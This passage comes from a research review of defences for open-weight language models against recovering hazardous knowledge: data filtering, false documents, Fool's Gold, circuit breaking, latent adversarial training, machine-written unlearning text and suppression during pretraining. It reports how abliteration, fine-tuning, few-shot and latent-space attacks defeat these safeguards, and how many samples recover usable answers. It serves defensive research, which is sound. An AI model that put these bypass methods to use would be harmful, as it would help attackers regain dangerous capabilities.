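One experiment could test all the explanations. O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered and unfiltered models as they stood at the end of pretraining. Researchers could anneal each model in four ways: with nothing added, with extra papers on harmless biology, with the separately rewritten false papers, and with documents that repeat a few consistent false accounts. They would then run the same fine-tuning attack on all eight resulting models.

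| Explanation | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|
| Better guessing | Harmless biology raises the filtered model's score about as much as the false papers do, and most of the rise remains when the test hides the questions |
| Surviving facts | The rise is concentrated on questions that the rewritten papers still answer correctly |
| Incoherent falsehoods | Consistent accounts produce false answers and slow relearning more than the rewritten papers do |
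| Little to overwrite | False documents lower the unfiltered model's score but not the filtered model's |

More than one explanation could be right. To show whether the models believed the documents, the test would need new multiple-choice questions that include the documents' false answer, along with open-ended questions.

The experiment would cost far less than the original study. Annealing took about an eleventh of the training, or roughly 1,400 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At the $4 per hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, one run would cost about $5,700. The two models with nothing added already exist, so the experiment would need only six new runs, which would cost about $34,000, not counting the documents and the attacks.

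### Later designs

Anyone can download the two corrupted models, but no published study appears to have tested them or repeated the experiment with better documents. Later work on false content used other settings.

Jose and Stastny wrote their documents about reward hacking with a structured pipeline and mixed them in equal parts with ordinary text, which avoided the incoherence and dilution seen in the *Deep Ignorance* papers. The model passed tests of whether it believed the documents, but this belief did not protect it in later training. If the same holds for hazardous subjects, a coherent false account might change a model's answers without making it harder to retrain.

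In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) tried a different form of deception on models that still had their hazardous knowledge. The defence targets abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes a model's ability to refuse. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual, but if someone removes its refusals, it tends to give fluent answers that contain a serious error.

To train this behaviour, Russinovich took the model's own harmful answers and changed one critical element in each, such as a quantity or the order of steps. The false value stayed the same across versions of an answer because an attacker can request many answers and compare them. If the errors varied, the attacker could more easily find the correct value by choosing the most common one. Separately rewritten papers have this weakness because their errors differ.

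Seven of the eight models tested met the criteria set in advance. After the attack, 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. Comparing 64 answers to each request still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests to Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more of the requests to some other models.

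A side experiment suggests a weakness in ordinary training on false content. Russinovich taught Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of responses before abliteration (the removal of refusals) but only 0.14% afterwards. When he simulated abliteration during training, the figures were 0.55% before and 99.98% after. Beliefs taught through false documents might be more durable than a marker phrase, but a developer who relies on them should check that they survive abliteration.

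*Fool's Gold* does not show whether false content helps a filtered model. Russinovich mentions that developers could combine his method with filtering, but all his models had the knowledge that the deception was meant to hide. He also excludes attackers who fine-tune on correct hazardous information, reasoning that they already have what the defence is meant to withhold. The false papers in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to help protect against that attack.

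Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with suppression during pretraining, which had a much larger effect on relearning than adding false documents. Suppression makes true text on the subject less probable instead of replacing it with false text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

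This measure can recover before knowledge of the facts does, but the suppressed model also remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one when the attack ended. The attack was short, at 2.09 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. But the result shows that training on the hazardous subject can make a filtered model more resistant to attack, depending on how the training uses the text.

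## What filtering leaves open, and which defences can be added

A filtered model lacks hazardous knowledge but can still use a hazardous paper if someone pastes it into the prompt, which is one reason the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers not to rely on filtering alone. Filtering also gives only partial protection against few-shot and latent-space attacks, slows relearning without preventing it, and does little about harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Researchers have proposed additional defences for each of these weaknesses, though retraining undoes some of these defences much faster than it undoes filtering.

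### Hazardous text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information from the prompt. They used their 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert would find hard without the abstract. Each model answered the questions closed-book, with only the question and options, and open-book, with the abstract added to the prompt.

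The filtered models did well on the open-book test, but filtered models with added circuit breaking did not, even though the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations even when the user supplies the text on the target subject.

The open-book test is easy by design, since a non-expert with the abstract should get every question right. It shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, but not that a filtered model could find the right papers, notice which ones were wrong and combine the rest into a working procedure. Experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If it is true, filtering would still give some protection against an attacker who connects the model to a search engine.

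O'Brien and colleagues give another reason not to overstate the problem. If a search tool can find the hazardous text, the attacker can use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. The argument is stronger for a single fact than for a long procedure, where much of the work is understanding and combining sources.

False beliefs might help here where ignorance can't. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models often kept their implanted beliefs even when the prompt contained the true account, so a model with a coherent false account of a procedure might misreport a paper that contradicts it. This would be easy to check by running the open-book test on such a model. Misreporting would also be a serious fault for a legitimate user who wanted an accurate summary. Circuit breaking has a milder version of this drawback, because a model that can't process papers on a subject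 is no use to people who work on that subject.

For closed models, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model would lack that knowledge when serving anyone else, and the company could withdraw a user's access without retraining it. This doesn't work for open weights because the company must control both the model and the database.

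None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood combined attacks. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no one had yet developed a tamper-resistant safeguard against supplying a model with hazardous text.

### How circuit breaking works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit breaking, a method meant to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Countless prompts might produce such an answer, but they should all put the model into similar internal states on the way, so the method targets those states.

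The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a small number of trainable weights to a second copy. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Run both copies on a harmful text and compare their activations at chosen layers. Adjust the trainable weights to make the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones.
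2. Run both copies on an ordinary text, and adjust the trainable weights to keep the new activations close to the old ones.
3. Shift the balance slightly from disruption towards preservation. Training begins with all the emphasis on disruption and ends with equal emphasis on each.

For the harmful texts, the quantity to minimise is

max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = (*h* · *h*′) / (|*h*| |*h*′|)

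Here *h* is the original model's activation and *h*′ is the new one. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the original was (3, 4). If the new activation is also (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the training pushes hard to change it. If the new activation is (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the training stops pushing. The new activation should then be useless to the later layers, which were trained to use the original direction.

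In Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breaking cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score on a test of conversation barely changed. The attacks changed the prompt, the opening of the model's reply or its activations, but none retrained the weights. The result is therefore good evidence that circuit breaking protects a closed model, but little evidence about whether it protects an open-weight model, whose weights an attacker can retrain.

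### How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for latent-space attacks by carrying them out during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that requires prompts, each with a desired output *y* and an unwanted output *ỹ*. For unlearning, the unwanted output is text the model should forget.

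Treat the model as two stages, with *f* turning the prompt *x* into activations and *g* turning those activations into an output. If *L* measures how improbable the model finds an output, each training step first looks for a small perturbation *δ* that makes the unwanted output as probable as possible:

choose *δ* to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*), with the size of *δ* capped

The step then leaves the perturbation in place and adjusts the weights *θ* to make the desired output more probable despite it:

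choose *θ* to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*)

The search for *δ* finds knowledge that is still easy to elicit, and the weight update then trains against it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such search, so it can leave a suppressed ability in place if normal prompts don't elicit it.

Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to two unlearning methods, then tried to undo the unlearning with very little data. They retrained the model on two passages from the collection it had been trained to forget, repeating them up to 20 times. The original model, Zephyr-7B, had scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and retraining raised it to 63.0%. With latent adversarial training added, unlearning lowered the score to 26.9%, and retraining raised it to 55.4%.

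Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so nearly all the recovered knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Across both methods and two subjects, retraining on very little data closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model. With latent adversarial training, it closed 59.9%.

### What they add to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six of their models' 32 layers, with and without latent adversarial training. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although the one with latent adversarial training tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

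Filtering and circuit breaking have different strengths. Circuit breaking alone resisted few-shot attacks better than filtering alone, while filtering resisted adversarial strings better on average. Against latent-space attacks, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better on multiple-choice questions and filtering did better on the cloze test. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resistant to few-shot attacks and more resistant to latent-space attacks. Most other scores stayed about the same, though resistance to fine-tuning may have improved slightly.

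The gain against few-shot attacks probably has the same cause as the open-book test result. In both cases, the prompt contains biology text that the model must process to benefit from it, and circuit breaking disrupts that processing. A better few-shot score therefore isn't evidence that the combined model knows less than the filtered one.

Retraining removes much of the added protection. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective in the study's unfiltered model. Che and colleagues broke every unlearning method they tested, including circuit breaking. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their tamper-resistant methods withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but that even the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and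 fluency.

A company that fine-tunes a combined model on its own documents could therefore lose the circuit breaking without noticing, while keeping most of the benefit of filtering. For an open-weight developer, circuit breaking takes little effort to add and puts an extra obstacle in front of people who only write prompts. It is more useful in a closed model, because outsiders can't retrain the model unless the company lets them.

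Adding defences can also make matters worse. Casper and colleagues list interference with other interventions among the known problems of editing a model's beliefs, along with poor generalisation and side effects on related beliefs. A developer who wanted to combine false documents with circuit breaking would need to test the two together, even if each had worked well alone.

### Machine-written textbooks for unlearning

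Circuit breaking and most unlearning methods need text on the subject the model should forget, and collecting it takes expert labour. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write it instead. Their documents resemble those used in synthetic document training, but they are meant to be accurate, and the training pushes the model away from them.

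The process needs only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides the subject into 10 branches. For each branch, it lists 20 topics at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800 topics. It then writes five textbook chapters on each topic. Zhu and colleagues split the resulting 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

They used this text with three unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, on two open models. For biology, they compared the text with the expert-selected papers from WMDP. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores after unlearning, where lower is better.

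| Model and method | Before | Expert-selected papers | Machine-written textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 67.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 71.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% |

Zhu and colleagues call the textbooks and the expert papers comparable. That is fair for cybersecurity, where the results were closer, but generous to the textbooks for biology, where the expert papers did better in five of the six comparisons on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability. The textbooks usually beat simpler substitutes, such as a list of key facts generated by GPT-4o-mini.

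The approach could help a developer who needs to cover a new subject quickly and has no experts available. Because it changes only the source of the text, there is no reason to expect it to make the unlearning method more resistant to retraining. The multi-step process resembles the one that Wang and colleagues used to write false documents, and both teams found that careful generation mattered. Zhu and colleagues attributed much of their improvement to variety in the text, which increased when they specified branches, levels and topics in advance.

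### Suppression during pretraining

Most unlearning methods start after the model has learned what the developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them for longer or during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in November 2026 using gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, on models trained without most medical text.

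They scored the documents in a web corpus for medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of its tokens. The suppression steps, one after every 50 ordinary ones, used the most medical quarter of the removed text. In outline, the two updates are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(kept text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(removed text)

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the prediction error, ∇*L* for the direction that increases it fastest, and *η* for the step size. The ordinary step makes the kept text more probable and the suppression step makes the removed text less probable. The multiplier *c* sets the strength of suppression, and was 5 in the smaller models and 3 in the largest. One extra step in 50 adds only about 2% to the number of training steps.

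The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each one-billion-parameter model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The last column shows the change in prediction error on ordinary web text before the attack, compared with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering | Change in error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
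| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering with RMU afterwards | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +0.01 |

Suppression and RMU used the same number of medical tokens, so the advantage did not come from more data. It seems to depend on suppressing the subject during pretraining. In the 521-million-parameter models, suppression over only the last 40% of pretraining, with the same number of suppression steps, gave 16.0 times the resistance of filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression throughout. A developer could therefore add suppression partway through pretraining, although the late start did more damage to the neighbouring subject of biology.

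One of their experiments shows again why scores measured before an attack are a poor guide. Training software sets each update using running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used shared averages in their smallest model, its error on medical articles rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which looked like far stronger suppression. But this version was worse, because it needed no more fine-tuning to recover than the one with separate averages, and its error on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

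#### Pushing away from the truth or towards a falsehood

Suppression and false documents both train a model on a subject that the filter has removed, but in different ways. A false document trains the model to predict a specific falsehood instead of the truth. If the real temperature is 85°C and the document gives 58°C, training makes "58" more probable. It also makes the surrounding words more probable, including the subject's real vocabulary and the style of its papers. Suppression by gradient ascent makes the whole passage less probable without training the model to predict anything specific in its place.

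This difference may explain part of the twentyfold advantage, because the measure of recovery depends on a grasp of scientific prose as well as medical knowledge. False documents give the model practice with the language of the subject, and an attacker's fine-tuning can build on that practice. Suppression weakens the model's command of that language, so an attacker has to restore it as well as the facts.

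Eldan and Russinovich avoided simply penalising the model for predicting the Harry Potter text, partly because this would also damage its ordinary English. Suppression during pretraining carries the same risk, but 50 steps of normal training follow each suppression step and can repair the damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two kinds of training complement each other for this reason.

They also compared gradient ascent with six other objectives in their smallest model. Four of these trained the model towards a specific target, such as treating every token as equally likely or imitating a weaker model. Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and general ability, which is some evidence against training a model towards a specific target on the unwanted subject. But none of the alternatives used coherent false text, so the experiment doesn't rule out that well-made false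 documents would work better.

#### How far the result goes

Even after the twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of training. At the batch size Glarou and Jaggi used, it is about 51 steps, which would take an attacker minutes, and it equals 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. When they continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one, but it had lost its advantage over the token-filtered model.

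Medicine was only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and it is a much larger subject than biological weapons. A developer trying to suppress a narrow hazardous field would have far fewer documents to use, and Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the number or choice of documents enough to show how many are necessary. Classifier errors also have worse consequences than in filtering, because the model trains against any harmless document mistakenly added to the suppression set, whereas a filter would only remove it.

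Each result comes from a single pretraining run, and the largest model had about a seventh as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. But suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size, and if it kept growing, suppression could become a substantial obstacle to relearning in large models. Suppression is the most promising addition to filtering so far for slowing relearning. Repeating the experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* corpus with the biology tests would show whether it also delays the recovery of facts.

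### Harms that need no special knowledge

Two studies from 2025 suggest that filtering can be unhelpful against behaviour that requires no specialist knowledge, such as insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of that text. They then gave every model the same safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, as a well-meaning user might. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

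| Pretraining data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of mildly unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals of requests based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Each of the last three rows adds to the one above. Training on only the safest text made the model comply more often, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having seen the harmful material it later had to refuse. Removing text also leaves a smaller, less varied corpus, which could explain some of the five-point rise. Marking unsafe text with a special tag during pretraining, then steering away from that tag when generating answers, lowered compliance further, to 8.4%. Anyone running an open-weight model can skip the steering, so the reduction to 20.0% is a better guide for open releases.

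The added text helped. It was machine-written, like the false documents in *Deep Ignorance*, but it kept the facts and taught the model how to treat them. For example, a caption about a lynching was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. This is a good way to teach attitudes, but it would defeat the purpose of a biology filter because it would put the hazardous facts back.

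In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, when given prompts designed to provoke it.

| Pretraining data | No treatment | Polite instruction in prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
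|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 32.12 | 36.30 | 19.82 | 38.86 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 29.07 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 27.45 |

Steering shifts the model's activations along a direction associated with toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues found that models trained on 4chan represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so steering could reduce it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering barely affected its predictions and still reduced toxicity more than strong steering did on the clean model.

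The finding is less useful for an open-weight release. Steering happens while the model runs, so a user can leave it off and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, changes the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken its effect.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing knowledge from propensity, a tendency to behave in some way. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to comply need only a certain style of response, which a model can learn from almost any text or from a few examples.

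The test used two of the assistants from *Safety Pretraining*, the same two used in the experiment with incompetent answers. On average, the filtered versions were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks than the unfiltered ones, the reverse of the result for biology. Circuit breaking protected the assistants, which fits its record as a defence against prompts. The 4chan experiment also supports the distinction. The model trained only on clean text still scored 41.40 for toxicity, so most of the behaviour did not depend on reading an openly toxic forum.

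The comparison is not controlled. The biology models and the assistants differed in size, training and filter, and O'Brien and colleagues scored one group on exam questions and the other on compliance with requests. A fairer test would train four otherwise identical models on the same corpus, filtered for biology, toxicity, both or neither. After a few-shot attack, graders would rate separately whether each model tried to help and whether its answer was correct. If the distinction between willingness and knowledge holds, the examples should make all four models willing to help, but only the two trained on the biology text should answer correctly.

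Filtering may not give lasting protection even when its target is clearly knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it failed to do so for a niche scientific topic. They also leave open what filtering can do where harmful and useful abilities overlap closely, as in cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person means to repair it or exploit it, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary programming text.

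Filtering may fail when a model can rebuild the missing ability from the text that remains. A model can assemble an insult from everyday words, and it may be able to infer a niche fact from the rest of the field. It is much less likely to reconstruct the whole field of virology from texts on cookery and law. This would explain why filtering has failed for both toxicity and niche topics. A developer could check for this problem before paying for a training run by giving a capable model only the text that would survive the filter and seeing how much of the missing material it can work out.
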